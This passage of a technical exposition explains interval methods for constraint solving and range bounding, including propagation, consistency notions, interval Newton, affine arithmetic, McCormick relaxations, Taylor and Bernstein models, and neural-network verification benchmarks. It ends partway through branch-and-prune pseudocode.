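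IBEX avoids pointless work by keeping a list of contractors still to run, which at first contains all of them. The program takes one off the list and applies it. If the box shrinks, the program puts back every contractor that uses a variable the applied contractor can change. This process, called propagation, ends when the list is empty.

Propagation may never reach its limit. The constraints y = x and y = x/2 have only the solution (0, 0). Starting from the box [0, 1]², the second constraint contracts y to [0, 0.5], and the first then contracts x to [0, 0.5]. The next round gives [0, 0.25] for both, and after k rounds the upper ends are 2⁻ᵏ. This continues forever in exact arithmetic, but in double precision with outward rounding, the box stops changing after 1,074 halvings, when the upper ends are the smallest positive number the format can represent.

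Practical solvers stop before the box reaches its limit. By default, IBEX does not propagate a reduction that removes 1% or less of a variable's range. Stopping early is safe because every intermediate box still contains all the solutions, but the remaining box may be far from the limit. With y = x and y = 0.995x on [0, 1]², each reduction removes only 0.5%, so propagation stops almost at once, although the only solution is again (0, 0). According to the IBEX manual, the threshold does not indicate how far the box is from the limit.

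Propagation can also stall before it removes anything. The constraints x + y = 0 and x − y = 0 again have only the solution (0, 0), but in the box [−1, 1]² their lines are the two diagonals. Each diagonal touches all four sides of the box, so a contractor that uses one constraint at a time cannot move any side inwards.

Splitting the box can restart contraction, and so can a technique called shaving. Shaving takes a slice at one end of a variable's range and runs the contractors on that slice alone. If the slice becomes empty, it contains no solution and the program can delete it. In the example, take the slice with x in [−1, −0.1]. The constraint x + y = 0 requires y in [0.1, 1] and x − y = 0 requires y in [−1, −0.1], so the slice is empty. The slice at the other end is empty too, which leaves x in [−0.1, 0.1]. Shaving is called 3B when it uses HC4 on the slices. It can shrink ranges more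 than HC4 alone, but it has to run HC4 many times.

### Hull consistency and box consistency

A box is hull consistent with a constraint if, for every variable, both ends of its range occur in solutions inside the box. The box then cannot shrink without losing a solution of that constraint. A box is hull consistent with a system if it is hull consistent with each constraint, so the stalled square is hull consistent with both lines. HC4-revise computes the hull-consistent box for a constraint if no variable repeats and if the function and the inverse functions for its variables are continuous. *Exploitation de la monotonie des fonctions dans la propagation de contraintes* (Araya, Trombettoni and Neveu, 2010) adds the continuity condition. Computing the hull-consistent box is NP-hard for arbitrary nonlinear equations.

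Benhamou, McAllester and Van Hentenryck (1994) proposed box consistency, a weaker condition that a solver can check with interval evaluation. To test x in a constraint f = 0, the solver replaces every other variable with its whole interval. It then evaluates f on two slices of x's range, each running from one endpoint to the nearest floating-point number inside the range. If both resulting intervals contain zero, the constraint is box consistent in x. The box is box consistent if this holds for every variable.

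To enforce the condition, a solver searches for the leftmost and rightmost possible zeros of f by repeatedly halving the range of x and discarding outer pieces where the enclosure of f excludes zero. For example, the constraint x + x = 1 on [0, 1] becomes x + x − 1 = 0. The enclosure on [0, 0.25] is [−1, −0.5], so the solver discards that piece, and it discards [0.75, 1] for the same reason. Repeating this narrows x to a tiny interval around 0.5, whereas HC4-revise removed nothing. Shorter pieces reduce the dependency problem because both occurrences of x must lie in the same small range. *Box consistency through Adaptive Shaving* describes a variant that trims the range inwards from both ends and works better on difficult problems.

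By definition, hull consistency is at least as strong as box consistency. When variables repeat, however, HC4-revise no longer achieves hull consistency, so enforcing box consistency often gives a tighter result in practice. This takes more computation, because a box-consistency procedure evaluates the constraint many times for each variable, while HC4-revise contracts all the variables in two passes. Xu and colleagues describe the common compromise of running HC4-revise first and then enforcing box consistency only for the variables that repeat.

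Both methods can fail on the same constraint. Araya and colleagues consider x² − 3x + y = 0 with x in [4, 10] and y in [−80, 14]. HC4-revise removes nothing. Box consistency with the formula as written removes nothing either, because interval evaluation bounds x² − 3x only by [−14, 88]. (The paper claims that box consistency gives hull consistency when only one variable repeats. Here that is true for the range of x but not for that of y.)

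The derivative with respect to x, 2x − 3, is positive on the whole range, so the left side increases with x. At x = 4 it equals 4 + y, which must be at most zero, and at x = 10 it equals 70 + y, which must be at least zero. This contracts y to [−70, −4], the tightest possible range.

Chabert and Jaulin (2009), in *Hull Consistency Under Monotonicity*, built a contractor called OCTUM on the same idea. Suppose f increases in every variable and f = 0 has a solution in the box. Lowering one variable x then requires raising others to keep f at zero, so the smallest possible x is either the lower end of its range or the solution of f = 0 with all the other variables at their upper ends. This gives hull consistency, up to a chosen precision, even if a variable appears more than once in f.

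Four contractors were compared on the equation x²y² − 9x²y + 6xy² − 20xy − 1 = 0, with x in [−3, 0] and y in [0, 3]. The search for all solutions alternated contraction with splitting.

| Contractor | Time (seconds) | Backtracks | Size of solution set |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC4 | 0.66 | 28,240 | 6,928 |
| Box consistency | 1.37 | 9,632 | 3,595 |
| 3B | 1.89 | 9,171 | 2,564 |
| OCTUM | 0.40 | 6,047 | 1,143 |

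Box consistency needed about a third as many backtracks as HC4 but took twice as long. OCTUM did best on every measure, but the test used a single equation chosen by OCTUM's inventors. Every variable in that equation repeats, which favours a method designed for repeated variables.

### The interval Newton contractor

The interval Newton method uses derivatives to contract a range. Let X be an interval with midpoint m, let f be differentiable, and let F′(X) be an enclosure of its derivative on X. If r is a root of f in X, the mean value theorem gives f(m) − f(r) = f′(t)(m − r) for some t between m and r. Since f(r) = 0, it follows that r = m − f(m)/f′(t) whenever f′(t) is not zero. So if F′(X) excludes zero, every root in X also lies in

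N(X) = m − f(m)/F′(X),

and replacing X by X ∩ N(X) loses no root.

For f(x) = x² − 2 on X = [1, 2], the midpoint is m = 1.5, with f(m) = 0.25 and F′(X) = [2, 4]. This gives N(X) = [1.375, 1.4375], and another step gives about [1.41406, 1.41442]. The width falls from 1 to 0.0625 and then to less than 0.0004. Chabert and Jaulin explain that the width after a step is at most a constant times the square of the previous width, as long as N(X) lies inside X. Otherwise progress can be slow, although for a strictly monotone function, expanding at the midpoint at least halves the interval each time.

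The method can also prove that a root exists. If F′(X) excludes zero and N(X) lies inside X = [a, b], then X contains exactly one root. Suppose the derivative is positive, with lower bound s, and f(m) > 0. Since m − f(m)/s lies in X, it is at least a, so f(m) ≤ s(m − a). Between a and m, f rises by at least s(m − a), so f(a) ≤ 0. By the intermediate value theorem, f has a root between a and m, and because f is strictly increasing, it has no other. The remaining cases are symmetric. In the example, N(X) lies inside [1, 2], so the first step proves that x² − 2 has exactly one root there. If N(X) and X do not overlap, X contains no root.

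For n equations in n variables, a common version is the Krawczyk operator,

K(B) = m − C f(m) + (I − C J(B))(B − m),

where m is the midpoint of the box B, J(B) encloses the matrix of partial derivatives on B, I is the identity matrix and C is usually the inverse of J(B)'s midpoint. Every solution in B also lies in K(B). If K(B) lies in the interior of B, then B contains exactly one solution.

This solves the stalled pair x + y = 0 and x − y = 0 in one step. The derivatives are constant, so C J(B) = I and the last term vanishes. Since f is zero at the midpoint (0, 0), K(B) is that single point, which also proves that the solution exists and is unique.

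Xu and colleagues describe the Hansen–Sengupta operator as a stronger alternative. It updates one variable at a time and uses each new range to compute the next. Both operators work poorly on large boxes, where the derivatives vary too much, and neither can confirm a multiple root. For x² = 0, for example, the derivative is zero at the root, so any enclosure of the derivative over an interval around the root must contain zero.

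### Linear programming over all the constraints

Another way to use several constraints together is to replace them with linear inequalities that every solution satisfies. These inequalities and the sides of the box define a polytope, a region with flat faces. A linear-programming solver then finds the smallest and largest value of each variable in the polytope, which takes two optimization problems per variable. IBEX implements this contractor as CtcPolytopeHull. Its manual gives the example of x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 on [−1, 1]². Neither constraint alone shrinks the square, but adding them gives 2x₁ ≤ 0, so the contractor reduces the range of x₁ to [−1, 0].

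For nonlinear constraints, the solver must first build the linear inequalities. Araya, Trombettoni and Neveu (2012), in *A Contractor Based on Convex Interval Taylor*, build them from bounds on the derivatives. They expand each constraint around a corner of the box, because expanding around the midpoint gives a butterfly-shaped region for each constraint, and finding the smallest box around an intersection of such regions is NP-hard. If [a, b] encloses the derivative of f on [l, u], then f(x) lies between f(l) + a(x − l) and f(l) + b(x − l), because x − l is never negative. The upper corner gives a similar pair of bounds. With several variables, each variable adds its own term to the bounds.

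Xu and colleagues give a system, x₂ = −x₁ and 2x₂ = (x₁ + 1)² − 2, for which neither hull nor box consistency can shrink the box [−1, 1]². The derivative of (x₁ + 1)² lies in [0, 4] on this box, so expanding from x₁ = −1 gives (x₁ + 1)² ≤ 4(x₁ + 1), and expanding from x₁ = 1 gives (x₁ + 1)² ≥ 4 + 4(x₁ − 1) = 4x₁. Substituting x₂ = −x₁ into the second equation gives (x₁ + 1)² = 2 − 2x₁. So 2 − 2x₁ lies between 4x₁ and 4x₁ + 4, which restricts x₁ to [−1/3, 1/3]. The range of x₂ shrinks to the same interval. The solution is x₁ ≈ 0.236, x₂ ≈ −0.236.

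Choosing the corner that gives the tightest inequalities is NP-hard under the measure that Araya and colleagues analyse. Their experiments suggest that even the best corner would hardly improve on a random one, so they use a random corner and the one opposite it. Unlike the interval Newton operators, their contractor accepts inequalities and any number of equations, but it lacks their fast convergence near a solution. Because linear-programming solvers use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the method corrects each result with interval arithmetic so that rounding cannot remove a solution.

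*Asymptotically minimal contractors based on the centered form* (2023) combines linear approximations of several equations using a variant of Gauss–Jordan elimination. Its contractor is asymptotically minimal: the box it returns approaches the smallest possible box as the input boxes shrink.

Solvers usually run fast contractors first and slower ones later. According to Xu and colleagues, IBEX's equation solver, IbexSolve, runs HC4, then an adaptive form of shaving, then an interval Newton operator, and finally linear programming. The solver RealPaver combines HC4, box consistency and the Hansen–Sengupta operator. Xu and colleagues tested both solvers on a dataset that includes 581 systems from the literature. IbexSolve was faster overall, though not on every system.

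Their results also suggest that IbexSolve misses solutions in rare cases. By definition, a contractor never removes a solution, so if solutions are really being lost, some part of the program does not do what the theory requires.

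## Tighter bounds that keep track of shared variables

Natural interval evaluation keeps only a range for each intermediate result. More accurate methods carry extra information from one operation to the next, such as a derivative, a linear function or a polynomial. This takes more computation and does not always produce a tighter enclosure.

We can compare the methods using f(x) = x(1 − x) on two boxes, [0, 1] and [1/4, 1/2]. On [0, 1], the range is [0, 1/4] and the natural interval extension gives [0, 1]. On [1/4, 1/2], the range is [3/16, 1/4] and the natural extension gives [1/4, 1/2] × [1/2, 3/4] = [1/8, 3/8], which is four times as wide as the range.

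### The mean value form

The mean value theorem, on which the interval Newton method also rests, gives f(x) = f(m) + f′(t)(x − m) for some t between x and the midpoint m. If F′(X) encloses the derivative on X, then f(x) lies in

f(m) + F′(X) × (X − m)

for every x in X. This enclosure is the mean value form. To compute it, a program stores an interval for the derivative of each intermediate result as well as one for its value. At a multiplication it applies the product rule, by which uv has the derivative u′v + uv′.

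For x(1 − x) on [0, 1], the derivative lies in 1 × [0, 1] + [0, 1] × (−1) = [−1, 1]. Since f(1/2) = 1/4, the mean value form is

1/4 + [−1, 1] × [−1/2, 1/2] = [−1/4, 3/4].

This enclosure is as wide as the natural extension [0, 1], but has a tighter upper bound and a looser lower bound. Both enclosures are valid, so a program can intersect them to get [0, 3/4].

On [1/4, 1/2] the derivative lies in [1/2, 3/4] − [1/4, 1/2] = [0, 1/2]. The midpoint is 3/8, where f equals 15/64, so the mean value form is

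15/64 + [0, 1/2] × [−1/8, 1/8] = [11/64, 19/64].

The natural extension, [8/64, 24/64], is twice as wide. The mean value form improves on small boxes because the derivative varies less there.

With n variables, the form has a term F′ᵢ(X) × (Xᵢ − mᵢ) for each one, so evaluating it requires an enclosure of every partial derivative. A backward pass through the expression graph computes all of them in a small multiple of the time it takes to evaluate f.

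### Affine arithmetic

Affine arithmetic stores each quantity as a linear expression in shared unknowns. Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003), in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, write it as

x = x₀ + x₁ε₁ + x₂ε₂ + … + xₙεₙ,

where the coefficients are known numbers and each noise symbol εᵢ is an unknown number in [−1, 1]. If two quantities contain the same symbol, they depend on the same source of uncertainty. The range of the expression runs from x₀ − r to x₀ + r, where r is the sum of |x₁|, …, |xₙ|.

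Addition and subtraction work coefficient by coefficient and lose nothing apart from rounding errors, so x − x is exactly zero. A product of two such expressions also contains quadratic terms, which the format cannot store. The standard rule, as Rump and Kashiwagi, in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, state it, replaces them with a new noise symbol. If the factors have central values c and d and coefficients γᵢ and δᵢ, the product becomes

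cd + Σ(cδᵢ + dγᵢ)εᵢ + (Σ|γᵢ|)(Σ|δᵢ|)ε_new.

On [0, 1], x = 1/2 + ε/2 and 1 − x = 1/2 − ε/2. The linear terms of their product, −ε/4 and ε/4, cancel, so the rule gives 1/4 + ε_new/4 and the enclosure is [0, 1/2]. On [1/4, 1/2], the factors are 3/8 + ε/8 and 5/8 − ε/8, and the rule gives 15/64 + 2ε/64 + ε_new/64, so the enclosure is [12/64, 18/64].

The remaining looseness on [0, 1] comes from the quadratic term −ε²/4, which lies in [−1/4, 0], though the rule allows it to be anything in [−1/4, 1/4]. A rule that also shifts the central value returns 1/8 + ε_new/8, whose range is exactly [0, 1/4]. *A New Algorithm for Chebyshev Minimum-Error Multiplication of Reduced Affine Forms* (Skalna and Hladík, 2017) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest possible error term for a product. Rump and Kashiwagi compared several rules that leave the central value unchanged. In a million random products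 with ten shared symbols, the standard error term was on average 7.5 times the smallest that such a rule allows, and a refined rule reduced this to 3.7 times. They expect little practical benefit, because the linear terms usually dominate the result.

Stolfi and de Figueiredo work through a product with partly shared uncertainty: x = 30 − 4ε₁ + 2ε₂ and y = 20 + 3ε₁ + ε₃. The linear terms in ε₁ are −80ε₁ and 90ε₁, which almost cancel. Affine arithmetic gives [496, 704], interval arithmetic gives [384, 864], and the true range is [512, 675]. (The paper gives 528 as the minimum, but setting all three symbols to −1 gives 32 × 16 = 512.)

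For a function of one variable, such as 1/x, the program chooses a line px + q and a bound Δ on its distance from the function, then adds Δ as the coefficient of a new symbol. The Chebyshev approximation makes Δ as small as possible. On [1, 2], it gives Δ ≈ 0.043 and a range of [0.41, 1], which is wider than the true range of [0.5, 1]. The min-range approximation gives the exact range but needs Δ = 0.125, so it retains less of the relationship between x and 1/x.

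Affine arithmetic can give looser bounds than interval arithmetic. For x = 2 + ε, which has the range [1, 3], the standard affine rule gives x × x = 4 + 4ε + ε_new, which has the range [−1, 9], while interval multiplication gives [1, 9]. The difference matters if the next step is 1/x², because affine arithmetic would then have to divide by a range containing zero. INTLAB, Rump's Matlab toolbox for verified computing, avoids this by storing an ordinary interval with each affine form and using both.

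Affine arithmetic does best on long chains of mostly linear operations. TUHH's *DEMOAFFARI A demonstration of the affine arithmetic package* repeatedly replaces (x, y) by ((x + 2y)/2, (y − x)/2), which moves every starting point towards zero by an average factor of 0.87 per step. Interval arithmetic has to enclose each tilted image in an axis-aligned box, and these boxes grow by about 21% per step, whereas affine arithmetic represents the tilted set exactly. The demonstration also encloses x − x³/6 − sin x on [0, 1], whose true range is about [−0.0082, 0]. Interval arithmetic returns [−1.0082, 1.0000] and affine arithmetic returns [−0.0809, 0.1169].

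The amount of work grows with the length of the computation, because each nonlinear operation adds a noise symbol whose coefficient later operations must carry. Skalna and Hladík call this the main deficiency of the standard method. Reduced affine arithmetic avoids this growth by collecting the new errors in a single term, but the information about where each error came from is lost.

### Linear relaxations and McCormick's inequalities

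A linear relaxation of an operation on a box is a pair of linear functions, one that never exceeds the operation's result on the box and one that never falls below it. For x² on [0, 1], such a pair is

x − 1/4 ≤ x² ≤ x.

The lower line is the tangent at x = 1/2, and it is valid everywhere because x² − x + 1/4 = (x − 1/2)². The upper line is the chord between the endpoints. Writing f as x − x² and substituting these bounds gives

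x − x ≤ x − x² ≤ x − (x − 1/4),

so f lies in [0, 1/4], which is exact. Natural interval evaluation of the same expression returned [−1, 1]. The linear bounds contain x itself, so the program can cancel it before it replaces anything with an interval.

On [1/4, 1/2], the chord is 3x/4 − 1/8 and the tangent at the midpoint is 3x/4 − 9/64, so f lies between x/4 + 1/8 and x/4 + 9/64. This gives the bound [12/64, 17/64]. In both cases the lines are parallel and coincide with the Chebyshev approximation that affine arithmetic would use. A linear relaxation may also use lines with different slopes, which an affine form with a symmetric error term cannot represent.

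A product of two variables needs planes instead of lines. For x in [a, b] and y in [c, d], the differences x − a, b − x, y − c and d − y are never negative, so their products are not negative either. Expanding four of these products gives the inequalities named after Garth McCormick, who published his relaxation method in 1976:

- xy ≥ ay + cx − ac, from (x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0
- xy ≥ by + dx − bd, from (b − x)(d − y) ≥ 0
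- xy ≤ by + cx − bc, from (b − x)(y − c) ≥ 0
- xy ≤ ay + dx − ad, from (x − a)(d − y) ≥ 0

In the running example, y = 1 − x and both variables lie in [0, 1]. The lower bounds, 0 and x + y − 1, both equal 0. The upper bounds are x and y = 1 − x, and the smaller of the two never exceeds 1/2, so the enclosure is [0, 1/2]. No concave upper bound for xy over the whole square can be below 1/2 at (1/2, 1/2), because the product is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). Neither corner satisfies y = 1 − x, but the relaxation must cover both. When x is restricted to [1/4, 1/2], the four inequalities give the exact range, [3/16, 1/4], because both lower bounds become 1/8 + x/4, which is at least 3/16, and one upper bound is the constant 1/4.

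A solver can put these inequalities directly into a linear program, with a new variable for each product. It can also apply McCormick's rules through the expression graph to obtain a convex function below f and a concave function above it. Zha, Villanueva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relaxation via Separable Estimators* that these functions have no simple formula, so a solver must recompute them at each point of interest. To bound f over the whole box, it also needs their slopes, or subgradients where they have kinks.

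The inequalities depend on a, b, c and d, so loose intervals for the factors weaken them. *Tighter McCormick Relaxations through Subgradient Propagation* (2017) uses the relaxations of earlier factors to narrow these intervals before relaxing the next operation. In one of its examples, a product of two logarithmic expressions, this tightens the result even though the original intervals came from Taylor expansions.

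### Taylor models

A Taylor model stores a polynomial P of a chosen degree q and an interval I such that f(x) − P(x) lies in I for every x in the box. With h = x − m, Taylor's theorem provides both for an elementary function:

f(x) = f(m) + f′(m)h + f″(m)h²/2 + … + f⁽q⁾(m)h^q/q! + R.

The remainder R lies in F⁽q⁺¹⁾(X) × (X − m)^(q+1)/(q + 1)!, where F⁽q⁺¹⁾(X) encloses the (q + 1)th derivative over X. Setting q = 0 gives the mean value form.

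To multiply P₁ + I₁ by P₂ + I₂, the program multiplies the polynomials and keeps the terms of degree q or less. The new interval must contain the discarded terms plus P₁I₂ + P₂I₁ + I₁I₂. For x(1 − x) on [0, 1], let h = x − 1/2. The factors are then 1/2 + h and 1/2 − h, and their product is 1/4 − h². A model of degree one keeps 1/4 and puts −h² into the interval [−1/4, 0], which gives the exact range [0, 1/4]. A model of degree two keeps the whole product and has no remainder.

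A polynomial with no remainder still has to be bounded. On [1/4, 1/2], the degree-two model is 15/64 + h/4 − h², with h in [−1/8, 1/8]. It equals f exactly, but interval evaluation still has a dependency problem because it bounds h/4 and h² separately, returning [12/64, 17/64].

Taylor models are most useful when large terms cancel. For x − x³/6 − sin x on [0, 1], expanding the sine around 0 to degree four gives x − x³/6 plus a remainder between 0 and 1/120. The polynomials cancel, leaving [−1/120, 0], or about [−0.0084, 0]. This interval is more than 20 times narrower than the affine enclosure and only slightly wider than the true range.

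A polynomial of degree q in n variables can have (n + q)!/(n! q!) coefficients, which is 1,001 for degree four in ten variables. Zha and colleagues add that the remainder is often too wide on large boxes. Kumar and Bajaj (2026) write in *A Cubic Underestimator for Deterministic Global Optimization* that global optimization solvers do not yet use Taylor models, because finding the minimum of a general polynomial over a box is NP-hard.

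### Bernstein expansions

The Bernstein expansion rewrites a polynomial so that its coefficients bound it. If p(x) = a₀ + a₁x + … + aₙxⁿ on [0, 1], then

p(x) = Σ bₖ C(n, k) xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with bₖ = Σ C(k, i) aᵢ / C(n, i).

The sum for p runs over k from 0 to n, the sum for bₖ runs over i from 0 to k, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The functions that multiply the bₖ are nonnegative on [0, 1] and sum to (x + (1 − x))ⁿ = 1. So for x in [0, 1], p(x) is a weighted average of the coefficients bₖ and lies between the smallest and the largest.

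For x − x², a₀ = 0, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1, which gives b₀ = 0, b₁ = 1/2 and b₂ = 1 − 1 = 0. The enclosure is [0, 1/2]. A program can tighten this enclosure by treating the polynomial as one of higher degree. For degree n, the coefficients bₖ are k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)), so the upper bound falls to 1/3 for n = 4 and to about 0.28 for n = 10.

Multiplication combines the stored coefficients directly. If the factors have degrees r and s and coefficients uᵢ and vⱼ, coefficient k of the product is the sum of C(r, i)C(s, j)uᵢvⱼ/C(r + s, k) over all i and j with i + j = k. The factor x has coefficients 0 and 1, and 1 − x has 1 and 0, so their product has 0, 1/2 and 0, as before.

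On another interval [l, u], the program substitutes x = l + (u − l)t and expands in t. For [1/4, 1/2], the polynomial becomes 3/16 + t/8 − t²/16, and its Bernstein coefficients 3/16, 1/4 and 1/4 give the exact enclosure [3/16, 1/4]. The end coefficients b₀ and bₙ are the values of p at the endpoints, so p attains the lower or upper bound whenever that bound equals one of them.

In *BERN-NN-IBF*, a tool for bounding neural networks, Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues define a related Bernstein construction whose coefficients are the function's values at equally spaced points. It approximates the function, but the coefficients alone need not enclose the function's range. For x(1 − x) on [0, 0.8] with degree two, these coefficients are 0, 0.24 and 0.16, while the function's maximum is 0.25. The exact Bernstein coefficients are 0, 0.4 and 0.16, which give a valid though loose bound.

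In several variables, the number of coefficients is the product of (degree + 1) over all variables. A polynomial that is quadratic in each of ten variables has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 coefficients. Fatnassi and colleagues state that the original BERN-NN's memory use and running time grow exponentially with the number of network inputs, and that the polynomial degree can double with each layer. Their newer tool stores the coefficients in compressed form to save memory.

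### Monotone and convex parts

A mixed-monotone decomposition replaces f(x) with a function of two arguments. Suppose g(a, b) rises with a, falls with b and equals f on the diagonal, so that g(x, x) = f(x). Then f on [l, u] lies in [g(l, u), g(u, l)], because for every x between l and u,

g(l, u) ≤ g(x, u) ≤ g(x, x) = f(x),

f(x) = g(x, x) ≤ g(u, x) ≤ g(u, l).

With several variables, l and u become opposite corners of the box and the same proof applies. The enclosure takes two evaluations of g, however many variables there are.

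The bounds depend on the choice of g. For f(x) = x(1 − x), g(a, b) = a(1 − b) meets the conditions on [0, 1]. It gives [g(0, 1), g(1, 0)] = [0, 1] on that interval and [1/8, 3/8] on [1/4, 1/2], both the same as natural interval evaluation. But f rises on [1/4, 1/2], so g(a, b) = f(a) also qualifies there and gives the exact range. For any f whose derivative is at least −k on the box, for some k ≥ 0, g(a, b) = f(a) + k(a − b) works. The program bounds a product of two non-negative factors by multiplying their decompositions, because each decomposition rises with a and falls with b.

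Every continuous function f has a g that gives exact bounds. For a ≤ b, let g(a, b) be the minimum of f on [a, b], and for a > b, let it be the maximum on [b, a]. Raising a or lowering b then never decreases g. But computing this g means solving the original bounding problem, so the method helps only when a good g is easy to find, for example because f is monotone.

Difference-of-convex splitting writes f = p − q, where p and q are convex. The graph of a convex function lies above its tangents and below its chords. Subtracting a chord of q from a tangent of p gives a linear lower bound on f, and subtracting a tangent of q from a chord of p gives an upper bound. With p = x and q = x², this calculation gave [0, 1/4] above.

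Zha and colleagues use the same idea for products:

uv = ((u + v)/2)² − ((u − v)/2)².

For u = x and v = 1 − x, the sum is 1 and the difference is 2x − 1, so the identity completes the square, turning x(1 − x) into 1/4 − (x − 1/2)², and the range is exact on both boxes. This works only if the program simplifies the sum and difference, as affine arithmetic does. Plain interval arithmetic bounds u + v by [0, 2] and u − v by [−1, 1], which gives [0, 1] − [0, 1/4] = [−1/4, 1], a wider range than multiplying the factors directly. For positive factors, Zha and colleagues also offer the form exp(log u + log v).

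When no convenient split is known, a solver can create one. The αBB method, which Kumar and Bajaj describe, adds a quadratic term large enough to make the function convex. In one variable, the lower bound is f(x) + α(x − l)(x − u), where the added term is never positive on [l, u] and α is at least half the largest value of −f″. For x − x² on [0, 1], f″ = −2 and α = 1, so the lower bound is x − x² + x² − x = 0, which is the exact minimum. This function is already concave, so its maximum is easy to find. The method needs more information about f than McCormick's rules do, because α depends on bounds on the second derivatives.

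### Convergence order

Convergence order measures how quickly an enclosure tightens as the box shrinks. Zha and colleagues define it in two ways. An enclosure method has Hausdorff order β if the computed interval is wider than the true range by at most a constant times wᵝ, where w is the diameter of the box. A pair of functions bounding f has pointwise order α if both are within a constant times wᵅ of f at every point of the box. Pointwise order α implies Hausdorff order at least α, but the reverse does not hold. For example, the constant bounds 0 and 1/4 give the exact range of f(x) = x(1 − x) on [0, 1], but the lower bound is 1/4 below f at x = 1/2.

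The running example shows the difference between orders one and two. For a box of width w centred at c inside [0, 1/2], the excess width is

- 2cw for the natural extension of x(1 − x),
- w² for the mean value form,
- w²/2 for affine arithmetic with the standard product rule,
- w²/4 for the chord and midpoint tangent of x².

With c = 3/8 and w = 0.01, the true range has width 0.0025. The natural extension exceeds this by 0.0075, making it four times as wide as the true range, while the mean value form exceeds it by only 0.0001. Halving the box halves the excess of the natural extension but quarters the excess of the others, which affects how many pieces a solver needs. Stolfi and de Figueiredo observe the same effect for x(10 − x). Interval arithmetic gives bounds five times as wide as the true range on both [3, 5] and [3.9, 4.1]. The standard affine rule gives bounds 1.5 times as wide on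 the larger interval and 1.05 times as wide on the smaller one.

The mean value form has order two for any function of one variable whose derivative enclosure F′(X) has width at most kw, where w is the width of X. Let M be the largest absolute value in F′(X). The form has width Mw. If M > kw, the derivative never has absolute value below M − kw, so the true range is at least (M − kw)w wide and the excess is at most kw². If M ≤ kw, the enclosure is at most kw² wide, so the excess is also at most kw².

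The table lists the enclosures of x(1 − x) and the Hausdorff orders for smooth functions. Values for the second box are in sixty-fourths for easier comparison.

| Method | On [0, 1] | On [1/4, 1/2] | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 0.25] | [12/64, 16/64] | |
| Natural extension | [0, 1] | [8/64, 24/64] | 1 |
| Mean value form | [−0.25, 0.75] | [11/64, 19/64] | 2 |
| Affine arithmetic, standard product | [0, 0.5] | [12/64, 18/64] | 2 |
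| Chord and tangent of x² | [0, 0.25] | [12/64, 17/64] | 2 |
| McCormick's four inequalities | [0, 0.5] | [12/64, 16/64] | 2 |
| Taylor model of degree 2, interval evaluation | [0, 0.25] | [12/64, 17/64] | 2 |
| Bernstein expansion of degree 2 | [0, 0.5] | [12/64, 16/64] | 2 |
| Mixed-monotone, g = a(1 − b) | [0, 1] | [8/64, 24/64] | 1 |
| Difference of squares, simplified | [0, 0.25] | [12/64, 16/64] | 2 |

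McCormick and αBB relaxations both have pointwise order two (*Convex Relaxations for Global Optimization Under Uncertainty Described by Continuous Random Variables*, 2017). Kumar and Bajaj report that no convex relaxation can do better for smooth functions in general. For example, the highest convex lower bound on −x² over a box of width w is the chord, which is w²/4 below the function at the midpoint. This limit doesn't apply to a Taylor model of degree q, because its polynomial need not be convex, and the model reaches order q + 1 or more. To keep that order, a solver must also bound the polynomial accurately. Using intervals or convex relaxations for that step can lose the higher order, as the Taylor row in the table illustrates.

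How fast the bounds tighten also depends on whether the function is smooth. On [−w/2, w/2], the lowest concave upper bound for max(0, x) is the chord, which equals w/4 at x = 0, where the function is zero. The pointwise error therefore shrinks only in proportion to w. Zha and colleagues observed this loss of quadratic convergence in a network with ReLU activations, for both McCormick's method and their own.

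### When the extra work pays off

If each variable occurs once, or if the function is monotone on the box, endpoint evaluation is exact and these methods are unnecessary. Otherwise the size of the box matters, because convergence order describes behavior only on small boxes. Zha and colleagues tested a standard two-variable function, a sum of polynomials multiplied by exponentials, on [−3, 3]². Its true range is [−6.55, 8.11], but on the full box both McCormick's method and their own had errors between 1,300 and 2,600.

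Their method, superposition relaxation, bounds a function between two sums of one-variable functions. For (x₁ + x₂)² on [0, 1]², for example, it gives

x₁² + x₂² ≤ (x₁ + x₂)² ≤ 2x₁² + 2x₂².

Bounding each term separately then gives [0, 4], the exact range. The one-variable functions need not be convex, so they can match several peaks of the original function, though they sometimes add peaks that the original does not have.

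On the two-variable test function, superposition relaxations were consistently tighter than McCormick relaxations, but they took 16 to 193 microseconds to compute, while McCormick relaxations took 1 microsecond, or 3 with subgradients. For a ReLU network trained to imitate the function, with four layers of 40 neurons, superposition took 1,390 to 5,750 microseconds and McCormick took 37, or 181 with subgradients. McCormick's error on the full box was more than twice as large. The times are not fully comparable, because McCormick's method was evaluated at a single point, while a superposition relaxation covers the whole box. On another test function, McCormick's method gave the exact range once the box was small enough, and superposition did not. Zha and colleagues leave open whether the tighter bounds would save time in a complete solver. Their implementation also ignores rounding errors.

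Neural networks contain long chains of weighted sums, where tracking shared variables helps most. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024) compares four methods on six networks with three to six layers. The symbolic method writes each neuron as a linear function of the inputs and adds a new variable for each ReLU whose input may be positive or negative. The separate method keeps one linear function below each neuron and one above, without new variables. The table gives output widths averaged over the six networks, and the computing time on a CPU for the network with the widest layers, which has four layers of 1,024 neurons.

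| Method | Output width, inputs 0.02 wide | Output width, inputs 0.1 wide | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 211 | 1,066 | 0.058 |
| Separate bounds | 22 | 420 | 11.1 |
| Affine arithmetic | 1.9 | 174 | 0.093 |
| Symbolic | 0.42 | 1.7 | 0.092 |

The symbolic method reduced the average width by a factor of more than 500 and took less than twice as long as plain intervals on this network. The same network dominates the averages, since plain intervals gave it an output width of 1,089 even for the narrower inputs. On the smallest network, with three layers of 50 neurons, the symbolic method reduced the width from 4.7 to 0.62, and the time rose from 0.0006 to 0.0038 seconds. The symbolic and affine methods are both described as enclosing each ReLU between the same two parallel lines, so the large gap between their results is hard to explain mathematically. It may come from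 how the two programs handle numerical errors.

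## Splitting the input region and what it costs

Most enclosures tighten as the box shrinks, so a solver that cannot settle a question on one box can split the box and try again on the pieces. The main difficulty is that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

### Branch-and-prune

Branch-and-prune alternates contraction with splitting:

```
waiting ← [initial box]
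kept ← []
while waiting is not empty:
    remove a box B from waiting
    B ← contract(B)
    if B is empty:
        discard it
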